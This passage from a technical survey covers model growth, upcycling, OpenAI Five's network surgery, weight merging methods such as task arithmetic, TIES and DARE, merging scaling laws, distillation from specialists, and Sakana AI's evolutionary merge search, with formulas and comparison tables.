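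This saving increases with scale, which seems to conflict with the earlier results, but the studies held different things constant. Shen and Du kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, so the early stage mattered less. Chen and Vegesna made the model larger as the compute budget grew, so it never trained far past its most efficient point. Developers who train a modest-sized model for a very long time to make it cheap to run should therefore expect the less favourable pattern that Shen and Du found.

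Some of the 1.55-fold advantage comes from a separate change to the network, which rescales the hidden state between blocks and adds back the output of an early block. This change alone made a standard model 1.25 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, growth contributed a factor of about 1.24, or a saving of roughly 19%. The researchers project that the combined advantage will reach 2.7 times at 10²⁵ FLOP. One prediction held when they tested it at 8 times the compute of the runs used to fit their curves, but 10²⁵ FLOP is about 8,000 times the compute of that test.

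The following table brings together the main measurements at equal loss.

| Study | Enlarged model | Saving | Includes the small model's training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Panda and colleagues | BERT-Base | 44.7% | Apparently not |
| Wang, Panda and colleagues | GPT2-Medium | 22.5% | Apparently not |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT2-Large, depth doubled | 37.0%, falling to 6.1% | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | 410 million weights | 35%, falling to 24% | Yes |
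| Du and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 35% | Yes |
| Chen, Vegesna and colleagues | 7.4 billion weights | 44% | Yes |

Developers have also released models built by growth, but these provide little evidence about savings. FLM-101B, a model with 101 billion weights, was enlarged during training on a reported budget of $100,000, but Du and colleagues point out that there was no model trained from scratch to compare it with. SOLAR 10.7B and LLaMA Pro were made by adding copied layers to finished models, mainly to improve those models. Skywork-MoE, which used upcycling, suggests a rule of thumb: upcycle only if the training budget for the mixture of experts is less than twice the budget used to train the dense model.

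### When a fresh start is cheaper

Liew and colleagues replaced that rule of thumb with a formula. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, upcycled them and measured the loss after different amounts of training. For mixtures with eight experts, of which each token uses two, the part of the loss that depends on data follows

16.3 × D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 ln D₁)

Here D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, and D₂ is the number used after upcycling. The rest of the loss is a constant plus a term that depends on model size. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so the upcycled model learns less from each further token.

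A mixture of experts trained from scratch starts with a much higher loss than an upcycled one but learns faster. According to the fit, doubling the training data reduces the data-dependent part of its loss by about 11%, compared with about 4% for the upcycled model. The model trained from scratch can therefore catch up if both train long enough.

For example, take a dense model with 1 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. According to the fitted formulas, upcycling it with 10 billion more tokens gives the loss that a mixture trained from scratch would reach with about 16 billion, a saving of 38% on new compute. If both get 100 billion new tokens, the mixture trained from scratch does slightly better, but the difference is about as large as the formula's typical error, so the two are effectively tied. Upcycling then no longer saves compute, even if the dense model's original training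 isn't counted.

Liew and colleagues also calculated a break-even point, assuming both stages use the same number of tokens. For a dense model with 1 billion weights, it is about 4 billion tokens per stage, and it is lower for larger models. Beyond that point, training a mixture from scratch to match the upcycled model takes fewer tokens than the second stage of upcycling alone. If no dense model exists yet, they found it better to train the final model directly.

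This is compatible with Wang and Ding's finding that later checkpoints make better starting points. They fixed the training budget after growth, and with a fixed D₂ the formula also predicts a lower loss for a larger D₁. The disadvantage appears only as the second stage gets longer. Wang and Ding also enlarged models that already had trained routers and specialised experts, whereas upcycling starts with identical experts. Liew and colleagues think that copies from a heavily trained model are so close to a good solution that they diverge little during further training. They have no theory that explains the formula, and they tested it only on models that are small by current standards.

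Similar problems occur outside upcycling. Liew and colleagues compare their result with ossification, the term Hernandez and colleagues used in 2021 for pretraining that leaves a model less able to benefit from fine-tuning. Loss of plasticity is a broader term for a network's declining ability to learn new things as training goes on. A warm start can also hurt generalisation, so that the network fits its training data as well as a fresh one but does worse on new data. In all these cases, the old weights help at first but later limit the network's performance.

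### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The longest documented experiment in repeatedly modifying one network produced OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI built it. Copies of one network with about 159 million weights controlled the five characters on a team. The network learned by reinforcement learning, mostly by playing against itself.

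The training run began on June 30, 2018 and lasted almost ten months. During that time, the team improved the network's design and training, and gradually let it use more of the game's features. Valve, the game's publisher, also released new versions with different rules. Many of these changes altered the size or meaning of the network's inputs and outputs, so the old weights no longer fitted. Retraining from scratch every two weeks or so would have been far too expensive.

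OpenAI's engineers instead performed what they called surgery. They calculated new weights that let the changed network play as well as before, then continued training. Where possible, they preserved the network's function exactly, using methods like those of Net2Net, for instance when they added inputs or widened layers. For other changes, they could only approximate it. They completed more than twenty surgeries, and many other attempts failed. One of the last moved the network to a new version of the game eight days before its most important match.

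OpenAI Five won that match on April 13, 2019, beating the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. Later that month it played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them. In total, the run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day, so the total is about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

The team then trained a second network from random weights to find out how much compute surgery had saved. This run, called Rerun, used the final game version, network design and training settings from the start. It took about 150 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 20% of the compute OpenAI Five had used. The paper gives the run's length as two months, but the dates it lists, May 18 to June 12, 2019, are less than four weeks apart.

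Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. It was still improving when the team stopped training it, and some of its settings had not yet reached their final values. OpenAI Five had stopped improving at a lower level of skill. Because OpenAI Five, the modified network, used about five times as much compute as Rerun and ended up weaker, the saving from growth was negative by the formula at the start of this comparison.

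Surgery was still useful. Rerun was possible only because the team had learned from the longer run which design and settings to use. Berner and colleagues estimate that retraining after each of twenty major surgeries would have taken 40 months instead of ten. If each retraining had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times what OpenAI Five used. Surgery also meant that the team always had a strong player on which to test new ideas. However, Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery once the task and design are settled.

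Why the older network was weaker is less clear. It may have lost plasticity, but the two runs differed in more than their starting weights. OpenAI Five spent months learning older versions of the game with settings that the team later abandoned, and had little time with the final version. Each kind of run was also done only once. The result is still good evidence that a network can keep its skill through every modification yet end up worse than one trained from scratch.

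### Has growth ever saved tenfold?

None of these comparisons between a grown model and an equivalent fresh one comes close to a tenfold reduction in compute, which would be a saving of 90%. The only larger figure is from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, whose grown model with 7.4 billion weights matched the 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3 on CORE, a collection of language tests, with about 20 times less compute. But OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and training methods have improved a lot since then. Against a standard model trained with the same modern methods, the advantage at that budget was 1.8 times, so most of the twentyfold difference must come from something other than growth.

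Shen and colleagues report that their grown version of GPT2-Large predicted Wikipedia text as well as the original GPT2-Base while using 15% of the compute, a nearly sevenfold reduction. The comparison is similarly uneven, because GPT2-Base is a smaller model that OpenAI had trained far past its most efficient point. On LAMBADA, the grown model needed 33% of the compute to match GPT2-Base.

A function-preserving enlargement of an already trained model starts at that model's loss, so matching that loss needs no further training and saves 100% of the new compute. Reaching a slightly lower loss may take less than a tenth of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. Savings this large are limited to modest improvements, and they shrink as the target loss falls further below the small model's.

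## Averaging models and adding task vectors

Unlike growth, merging needs little or no further training, but the merged model may output nonsense. The outcome depends on whether the donor models store the same skills in the same places, and on how badly their changes to the same weights conflict.

### Why independently trained networks don't average

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, and one hidden layer of two neurons. In network A, neuron 1 passes on x and has an outgoing weight of 3. Neuron 2 passes on y and has an outgoing weight of 1. For positive inputs, the network computes 3x + y. Network B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so it also computes 3x + y. Averaging the two networks position by position gives two identical neurons, each with incoming weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 2. For positive inputs, the averaged network computes

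2 × (0.5x + 0.5y) + 2 × (0.5x + 0.5y) = 2x + 2y

It treats x and y alike, although both originals had learned to give x three times the weight of y.

A layer of ten neurons has about 3.6 million possible orders. Song and Zheng put the number of equivalent arrangements at (n!)^L for a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each, so two networks trained from different random weights will almost certainly end up in different arrangements.

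Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, measures the damage with a quantity called the loss barrier. Imagine turning network A into network B by moving every weight in a straight line from its value in A to its value in B. The average of the two networks is the halfway point. For two networks with about the same loss, the barrier is

barrier = highest loss along the line − average loss of A and B

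If both networks have a loss of 2 and the loss rises to 5 between them, the barrier is 3. A barrier of zero means every mixture of the two networks works about as well as the originals.

In 2018, two groups independently found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stays low, a property called mode connectivity. Researchers had long pictured such networks as separated by regions of high loss. But a plain average lies on the straight line between two networks, where the loss can still be high, so a low-loss curve doesn't ensure that the average works well.

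### Putting the neurons back in order

Reordering one network's neurons can remove much of the barrier. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most trained solutions would have no barrier between them once their neurons were in matching order. Ainsworth and colleagues then developed Git Re-Basin, a set of methods for finding that order.

One method runs the same data through both networks and pairs the neurons that respond most alike. Another compares the weights directly, so it needs no data. Finding the best order of neurons for every layer at once is too hard to compute exactly, so this method solves one layer at a time. Ainsworth and colleagues got the best results by searching for the order that gives the lowest loss when the two networks' weights are averaged, but this requires an extra round of training.

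Even well-paired neurons are not identical, and averaging them weakens their signals. If two uncorrelated neurons each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.71. A correction called REPAIR rescales the merged network's signals so that their mean and spread match the averages of those in the original networks.

With three or more networks, the pairings can be inconsistent. Crisostomi used Git Re-Basin to map a network onto a second one, then a third, then back onto the first, and the result differed from the original. Crisostomi's own method maps every network to one shared order, which prevents this and raised accuracy by up to 20% when merging five networks. The tests used image classifiers. People who merge language models mostly avoid the problem by choosing donors that share a base model.

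### Why fine-tuned versions of one model do average

Networks don't need to share much training to stay compatible. Crisostomi recounts an experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. For standard image models, there was no barrier between the copies if they had first shared a short period of training. Fine-tuned versions of a language model share all of its pretraining, and fine-tuning then changes the weights only slightly.

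Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why small movements matter:

loss of the averaged model − average loss of the two models ≤ (C ÷ 8) × (distance between the models)²

Here C is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, and the distance is the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. If two models are ten times closer, the largest possible damage is a hundred times smaller.

The simplest use of this is the model soup, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022. Developers often fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the run that scores best and discard the rest. A soup instead averages the runs' weights, or adds runs to the average one at a time and keeps those that help. Because all the runs learn the same task, the average keeps what they have in common while some of their individual errors cancel out. It also uses training runs that the developer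 has already done to try out settings.

### Adding task vectors

Merging models fine-tuned for different tasks is harder, because each donor has learned something that the others have not. Ilharco and colleagues developed the standard approach, task arithmetic. It describes each donor by its task vector, the difference between the fine-tuned weights w_i and the base model's weights w_0:

t_i = w_i − w_0

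The merged model is the base plus a scaled sum of the task vectors:

w = w_0 + s × (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n)

The scale s is a single number that developers usually choose by testing several values. Setting it to 1/n gives the plain average of the donors. Developers can also make a base model less toxic by fine-tuning a copy of it on toxic text and subtracting the resulting task vector from the base.

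It may seem odd that skills can be added like this. Crisostomi's explanation is that task vectors resemble gradients. Suppose each donor took a single training step on all its data, with learning rate r and gradient g_i. Then t_i = −r × g_i, and adding up the task vectors gives

w = w_0 − s × r × (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n)

This is exactly one step of training on all the tasks together. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and each donor computes its later gradients at weights the other donors never reach. The match is therefore only approximate, and it gets worse with larger learning rates and a more sharply curved loss.

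### When donors disagree

Suppose that a model has only two weights and that two donors have the task vectors

t_1 = (0.5, 0.2) and t_2 = (−0.3, 0.2)

Both donors made the same change to the second weight but moved the first in opposite directions. Averaging gives (0.1, 0.2), which leaves the first weight almost unchanged. Adding the vectors with s = 1 gives (0.2, 0.4), which moves the second weight twice as far as either donor did.

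A method called TIES tries to reduce this interference. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, describe its three steps:

1. Set the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, since they are probably noise.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and note whether the total is positive or negative.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

Assume no entry here is small enough to drop. For the first weight, the entries sum to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is positive, so TIES keeps 0.5 and discards −0.3. For the second weight, both entries are positive and their average is 0.2. The result is (0.5, 0.2).

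This happens to equal t_1. TIES kept the first donor's change in full and dropped the second donor's conflicting one, whereas averaging would have weakened both. On that weight, the merged model is 0.8 away from the second donor, compared with 0.4 after averaging. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the second donor's performance relied on its change.

DARE sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.2 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 2 the rest of the time, so its expected value is still 0.2. The resulting vectors share fewer nonzero entries, and developers then combine them with task arithmetic or TIES.

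Fisher merging gives more influence to the donor for which a weight matters more:

merged weight = (F_1 × w_1 + F_2 × w_2) ÷ (F_1 + F_2)

F_i is the Fisher information, an estimate of how much donor i's predictions change when that weight changes slightly. If the base weight is 0 and the first donor's Fisher value is three times the second's, the conflicting weight in the example becomes (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.3. Estimating these values requires gradients. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that Fisher merging needs about as much memory as full fine-tuning, which removes one of the main advantages of merging.

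These methods are all rules of thumb. *Model Merging by Output Space Projection* (Evans, 2026) instead calculates the best mixture for a given set of examples. It allows a separate scale for each row of each donor's update, and picks the scales that bring the merged model's outputs closest to the desired ones. If the network responds roughly linearly to the updates, this is a standard optimisation problem with a single best value that a computer can find. The approach had a lower output error than task arithmetic, soups and DARE on the same validation data. It also gives some warning of failure, because it shows how much of the base model's error the donors' updates can correct.

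### Moving a task vector to a newer model

When a developer releases a new version of a base model, everyone who fine-tuned the old version has to decide whether to do it again. Task arithmetic suggests a shortcut:

new fine-tuned model = new base + s × (old fine-tuned model − old base)

If a weight went from 1.0 in the old base to 1.5 after fine-tuning, the difference is 0.5. With s = 1, adding that difference to a value of 1.2 in the new base gives 1.7. This takes a few operations per weight, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to repeat the fine-tuning.

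Reusing the old task vector is likely to work only if the new version has the same architecture and was trained further from the old one. If the developer trained it from new random weights, its neurons are in a different order and the task vector changes the wrong ones. Even with a shared origin, the task vector may not suit the new weights, because the gradients that produced it came from a different starting point.

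Models with a common ancestor can still be incompatible. He et al. point out that merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat badly damages performance, although both come from Llama 2. They give differences in tokenisation and architecture as typical reasons for such failures. They also list the reuse of earlier model versions as an open question for merging, so there is much less evidence for it than for combining donors made from the same base.

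### How much each extra donor adds

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how a merged model's loss on new text changes as the number of donors grows. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights and fine-tuned nine specialists from each, covering five branches of mathematics, three sciences and programming. They then merged different subsets of the nine with four methods (averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE), making 10,866 merged models in total.

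For a base model with N weights and k donors, the average loss follows

loss = L* + B × N^(−β) + A₀ × N^(−γ) ÷ (k + b)

The other symbols are constants fitted to the measurements. The first two terms add up to a floor, which is the loss that merging would approach with unlimited donors. Part of the floor, L*, would remain even for an infinitely large model. The last term is the extra loss from having only k donors. If b is zero, the second donor removes half of the extra loss present with one donor, the third removes a sixth of it, and the tenth removes only 1/90.

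This pattern resembles the effect of averaging repeated measurements. Each task vector combines a change that the donors share with a deviation specific to one donor. Averaging k vectors shrinks the variance of the deviations in proportion to 1/k. Near a good solution, the loss rises with the square of the deviation, so the extra loss shrinks at the same rate. More donors bring the merged model closer to what the average donor learned, but getting below the loss floor requires a larger base model or better donors.

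Most of the gain comes from the first several donors. Five gave about 85% of the improvement from all nine, and six gave about 90%. The choice of donors and method also mattered less as the number of donors grew. At 32 billion weights, the four methods differed by no more than about 2% once there were eight donors. Wang, Gu and colleagues could predict the gain from larger numbers of donors using merges of one, two and four, so a developer can find out with little effort whether more donors are worth having.

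They also conclude that larger models are easier to merge. With all nine donors, the loss fell from 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.430 at 32 billion. This is weak evidence by itself, because a larger model predicts text better even without merging. The term for the extra loss from having few donors shrank only slightly with size, and in some domains not at all. Studies that compare each merged model with its own donors provide better evidence.

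The law is also a limited guide to useful skills, because it describes loss, and scores on practical tests level off sooner. With two Llama models, these scores rose quickly up to about three donors and then flattened. The donors in the main experiments were also unusually compatible, since all nine specialists were trained with the same settings on solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1. However, the same curve fit a larger pool of 16 domains, which included Japanese and medicine.

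Wang, Gu and colleagues report that merging nine specialist models comes close to the performance of a model fine-tuned on all the domains at once, while using negligible computing time. That time doesn't include training the specialists. By He and colleagues' estimate, training several specialists takes about as much compute as training a single model on all the tasks. Merging therefore saves compute mainly for people who can get the specialists from someone else.

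### Merged models against their donors and multitask training

Developers can judge a merged model by comparing it with the donor models it came from or with a multitask model trained on all the donors' data together.

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments with Google's PaLM 2 models, which had between 1 billion and 64 billion weights. They expressed each merged model's score as a share of what the specialists achieved on their own tasks. When they merged 8-billion-weight specialists made from the pretrained model, this share fell from 0.66 with two specialists to 0.39 with eight. It fell only from 0.91 to 0.86 when the specialists came from an instruction-tuned model, which had already been trained to follow instructions in general. Larger models also kept more of their specialists' skills, and at 64 billion weights all four merging methods gave similar results.

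The merged models did better on tasks that none of the donors had trained for. When Yadav and colleagues merged more than six instruction-tuned specialists with at least 24 billion weights each, the merged model beat a multitask model on these new tasks. The tests were fairly simple by current standards and included completing sentences and working out which person a pronoun refers to.

MergeBench (He et al.) uses harder tests and newer models. Its specialists are Llama and Gemma models with 2 billion to 9 billion weights, each fine-tuned for mathematics, programming, multilingual tasks, safety or following instructions. It compares eight methods of merging them. The best methods kept about 80% of the specialists' performance with the smaller pretrained models and more than 90% with the larger ones, so the merged model is usually still worse than each specialist at that specialist's own task.

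Multitask models were generally better than merged ones on the five trained skills, but they lost more of the base model's knowledge of other subjects. This agrees with the results of Yadav et al. Merging keeps the weights closer to the base model's, which protects general abilities but limits how much of each new skill the merged model gains. He et al. suggest merging when a good balance of training data is hard to find, and multitask training when the tasks don't conflict.

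Both studies used specialists that researchers had trained for the purpose. Models downloaded from the internet are a much messier collection. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging with twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, on 16 standard tests. The table shows the average change from the base model, in percentage points. TSV-Merge and Iso-C are newer methods that find the main directions in the donors' updates and adjust them to reduce interference. Model Stock moves from the base toward the donors' average, and moves a shorter distance when the donors' updates point in different directions.

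| Method | Two donors | Twelve donors |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of these methods, gave a consistent gain, of about one point. TSV-Merge comes from the research in Crisostomi's thesis, where it improved results by up to 15 points when merging models for 20 image-recognition tasks. Its failure here suggests that methods designed for separate, well-defined tasks don't work on a random collection of language models. Hitit and colleagues found that TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base model than the other methods did, which probably explains the damage.

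The comparison may be a little unfair to TIES because Hitit and colleagues scaled its updates by 0.1, a value they chose after testing several. The 0.5 in the example with two donors would shrink to 0.025 under their formula. Updates that small barely change the base model, so they can't harm or improve it much.

Only a quarter of the fine-tuned donor models beat the base, and on average the donors scored 1.1 points lower. Some may be better than their scores suggest, because the tests left out the chat formatting that many fine-tuned models expect. Even so, merging twelve mostly weaker models produced one slightly better than the base, which fits the idea that averaging cancels out errors specific to each donor.

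Hitit and colleagues also compared task arithmetic with the best donor. With twelve donors, task arithmetic scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher for three of the four base models and 0.6 points lower for Llama 3.1 8B, which had one unusually strong fine-tuned version. The wins are less convincing because, according to the paper's own figures, 75% of the Qwen3 4B donors and 67% of the Qwen3 8B donors scored higher than the donor used as the best. For someone who only wants the strongest model, testing the available donors and keeping the best is a serious alternative to merging.

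### How laboratories have used merging

Merging first became common among hobbyists and small research groups, who can do it without a large computer. Crisostomi estimates that about 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, are merges. Laboratories have also used merging, mostly in its simplest form. Meta averaged versions of Llama 3 trained with different settings, and Google used merging for Gemma 2.

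Averaging can also help during a single training run. Each checkpoint is trained from the one before, so their weights correspond, and averaging them smooths out the random movements between training steps. Some developers average checkpoints during pretraining instead of lowering the learning rate at the end.

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a more ambitious use. Command A is a 111-billion-weight language model for businesses. Cohere first trained a general model to follow instructions, then made six specialists from it, for programming, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, long documents and answering questions from retrieved documents. It merged the six, trained six new specialists from the result with reinforcement learning and related methods, and merged those. A final round of training repaired flaws left by the merging and improved the model's writing style.

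Cohere used plain weighted averages after finding no significant improvement from task vectors or a method that averages along a curve. Raising one specialist model's share usually improved the merged model in that area. But the shares have to add up to 1, so the other specialists lost influence, and the effects were hard to predict. The team looked for good shares by hand and by trying small variations. Other researchers have automated this search.

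Conflicts sometimes came from trivial causes, such as formatting differences between the specialists' training data. To find the conflicts, Cohere made merges that left out one specialist at a time and checked whether the rest improved. It also gave every specialist some training data from the other areas to keep them compatible. Cohere concluded that consistency between the specialists mattered more than how good each one was.

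Merging took little time, but Cohere tracked about 500 performance measures, and testing each candidate took a lot of compute. He et al. had the same problem on a smaller scale. In their tests, choosing the settings for TIES and DARE could take longer than everything else combined, whereas a plain average has no settings to choose.

### Distilling specialists into one model

In 2026, many developers still trained separate specialists but stopped relying on weight averaging to combine them. They used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from all the specialists. The student writes an answer to a task, and the specialist for that kind of task calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. Training then brings the student's probabilities closer to the specialist's. Because the student trains on its own answers, it learns how to continue after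 its mistakes, which copying finished answers would not teach it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this approach for specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and instruction following. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports combining twelve specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) two.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining five specialist models by distillation instead of merging their weights. According to the report, weight averaging and task arithmetic often produce a see-saw effect, where improving one skill makes another worse. Distillation avoids adding up conflicting weight changes because the student model can find its own weights that reproduce what each specialist does. This matters more when the specialists have trained separately for a long time and their weights have moved further apart, which is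 also when the bound on averaging error becomes loose.

Distillation takes much more compute than merging. For each token, the student needs about 2 FLOP per weight to generate it and 6 to train on it, and a teacher of the same size needs another 2 to score it. With 7 billion weights and 100 million tokens, the total is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly five hours on the chip that would take a year to pretrain the model. Merging seven such models takes about 10¹¹ FLOP, or far less than a second. The teachers also take up memory. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists have 250 billion weights each, too many to keep on the AI chips together, so its developers stored them in ordinary memory and loaded them one at a time.

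Some of these pipelines still use merging. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists made from one Qwen model that handles images and text, and uses the result as the student. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) also uses merging only to prepare the student, because merging makes the student's predictions more like the teachers' before distillation begins.

*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for a form of distillation that needs no training. For a single linear layer, a formula from RegMean, an existing merging method, directly gives the weights that best reproduce every specialist's outputs on that specialist's inputs. The formula needs only statistics about the layer's inputs, which the paper's method collects by having models write answers. Using answers written by the student, which are central to ordinary on-policy distillation, did not improve the result.

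## Searching for better merges by evolution

Someone who merges three models with DARE and TIES has to choose at least six numbers: for each donor, how strongly to add its task vector and what share of the vector's entries to keep. Nobody can tell in advance which values will work. Cohere's engineers looked for good settings largely by hand, but an evolutionary algorithm can automate the search by testing many combinations and using the best ones to decide what to try next.

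The Tokyo company Sakana AI made this approach well known. Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, describe a search that works roughly as follows:

1. Draw a small group of recipes at random around a starting point.
2. Merge the donors according to each recipe.
3. Let each merged model answer a set of test problems and record the share it gets right.
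4. Move the centre of the random draw toward the recipes that scored best, and adjust how far the draw spreads in each direction.
5. Repeat from step 1, and at the end keep the recipe with the highest score.

The search needs no gradients, so a machine that can run the merged model has enough memory for the search. Akiba and colleagues used a standard algorithm called CMA-ES. Their settings give nine recipes per round when there are six numbers to choose, so their limit of 1,000 recipes allowed about 111 rounds.

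### Mixing weights or rearranging layers

A recipe can specify how to mix the donors' weights, and the settings can differ between layers. Akiba and colleagues tried different settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, so their main model uses two numbers per donor.

A recipe can also leave every layer's weights unchanged and specify the order in which data pass through layers from several models. After layer 10 of model A, for example, the hidden state might go to layer 12 of model B. With two 32-layer models and a path of 60 steps, each step can use any of the 64 layers or none, so there are 65⁶⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁰⁸, possible paths. To reduce this number, the team listed all 64 layers in order three times and let the search decide only whether to keep or skip each of the 192 entries. That leaves 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possibilities, which an evolutionary search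 can explore without testing them all.

A layer in a rearranged model may receive a hidden state unlike any it received in training. To compensate, the search also chooses a number to multiply the hidden state by at each jump between layers. Removing these numbers from a finished model reduced its performance by more than 20%.

### The Japanese mathematics model

Akiba and colleagues wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they merged one Japanese model with two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. They scored merge recipes on 1,069 translated school problems and tested the best ones on 250 others. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The last column of the table is an average over nine tests of general Japanese.

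| Model | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B (Japanese donor) | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B (mathematics donor) | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B (mathematics donor) | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Merge with mixed weights | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Merge with rearranged layers | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Merge using both methods | 55.2 | 66.2 |

These were strong results for early 2024, when GPT-3.5 scored 50.4% on the same mathematics problems and Llama 2 70B scored 18.0%. Most of the improvement came from mixing weights. The 3.2-point difference between the first and last merges amounts to eight problems, which could easily be chance.

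The search itself improved the merge. Merging the same three donors with TIES and DARE, using settings from a popular guide, gave only 35.2%, and TIES alone gave 4.4%. Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each donor on the 1,069 problems. The best of these models scored 43.2%, but its general Japanese score fell from 60.1 to 55.9.

Merging made better use of a small set of problems than fine-tuning did, but the search took far more compute. Testing 1,000 recipes on 1,069 problems required about 1.07 million answers. Answering takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, so 1,000 passes through the problems took about 110 times as much compute as three passes of fine-tuning. If a typical answer had 300 tokens, the search took about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly as much as fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens. The search over layer orders tested 12,800 candidates.

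Most of this work goes into answering test problems, and Crisostomi's method, MERGE³, reduces it by using fewer of them. The method borrows item response theory from educational testing. The theory treats each question as having its own difficulty, so a model's answers to a few well-chosen questions can predict its score on the full set. Crisostomi reports reducing the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of up to 50 while preserving the quality of the result. For Sakana's search, a 50-fold reduction would mean about 21,000 answers instead of 1.07 million.

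### New ability or new combination?

The merged models solved some problems that all three donors had failed, at least partly because the scoring rule required both a correct answer and an explanation in Japanese. A mathematics donor got no credit for a correct solution explained in English, and the Japanese donor often couldn't find the answer. A model with both skills can therefore pass where all three donors fail, even if it is no better at mathematics than the mathematics donors or at Japanese than the Japanese donor.

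The merged model still has a useful skill, since it solves mathematics problems in Japanese better than any of its donors. To show that the search also produced new mathematical skill, one would have to compare the merged model with the mathematics donors on problems in English.

The choice of donors also limits what the search can find. In a separate experiment, Akiba and colleagues added eight models irrelevant to the task to the pool, and the merged model's score on Japanese mathematics fell from 50.0% to 40.8%. Each added model gave the search more numbers to choose, and it did not find settings as good as before within its budget, even though it could have given those models no weight.

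### When merged models become parents

Akiba and colleagues reused a merged model as a donor once. They took the model with mixed weights and searched for a way to interleave its layers with those of the Japanese donor. Compared with the mixed-weights model, the resulting model (the last merge in the table) improved in mathematics from 52.0% to 55.2%, but its general Japanese score fell from 70.5 to 66.2 and its size grew from 7 billion to 10 billion weights.

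A later Sakana method, described in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them. Each merge uses a random mixing ratio and a random point at which to split the list of weights. The child might take 70% from parent A and 30% from parent B before the split, and the reverse after it. If the child does better than the worst model in the archive, it enters the archive and can become a parent itself. The splits accumulate over many generations, so different parts of the network can have quite different mixtures without anyone choosing the boundaries beforehand.

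Merging makes models more alike, which leaves later generations with less to combine. Abrantes and colleagues counter this by splitting the credit for each problem among the models in the archive that solve it. If five models solve a problem, each gets a fifth of a point. A model with a rare skill can therefore survive even if its overall accuracy is mediocre. The algorithm also chooses the second parent for its ability to solve problems the first one fails.

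Abrantes and colleagues tested this on a tiny network with 19,210 weights that recognises handwritten digits. Starting from random weights, an ordinary genetic algorithm that merged models improved faster at first than one that didn't, but then settled on a worse solution because its models had become too similar. This happened earlier when the competition for credit was weaker. With competition, the method reached much higher accuracy than the other merging methods. They also used it to merge language and image models, and report that the merged models kept abilities that the search had not scored.

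Even a varied archive limits the weights that merging can produce. If one donor has 0.2 for some weight and the other has 0.6, any average of the two lies between these values, and so does any average of those averages. Split points allow a different mixture for each part of the network but don't change this limit. Sakana's method loosens it slightly by moving along an arc instead of a straight line. Recipes can also exceed the limit by amplifying the task vectors, as the best recipe in the Japanese experiment did with mixing weights that summed to nearly 2, but this only extends changes that the donors' training had already made.

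New values have to come from somewhere else, such as random changes to the weights, called mutations. Abrantes and colleagues used mutations when they started from random weights. They left mutations out when they started from two trained specialists, one for the digits 0 to 4 and one for 5 to 9, because they considered random mutations ineffective in larger models. The runs that started from specialists reached lower accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the lack of mutations.

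### Random changes around a trained model

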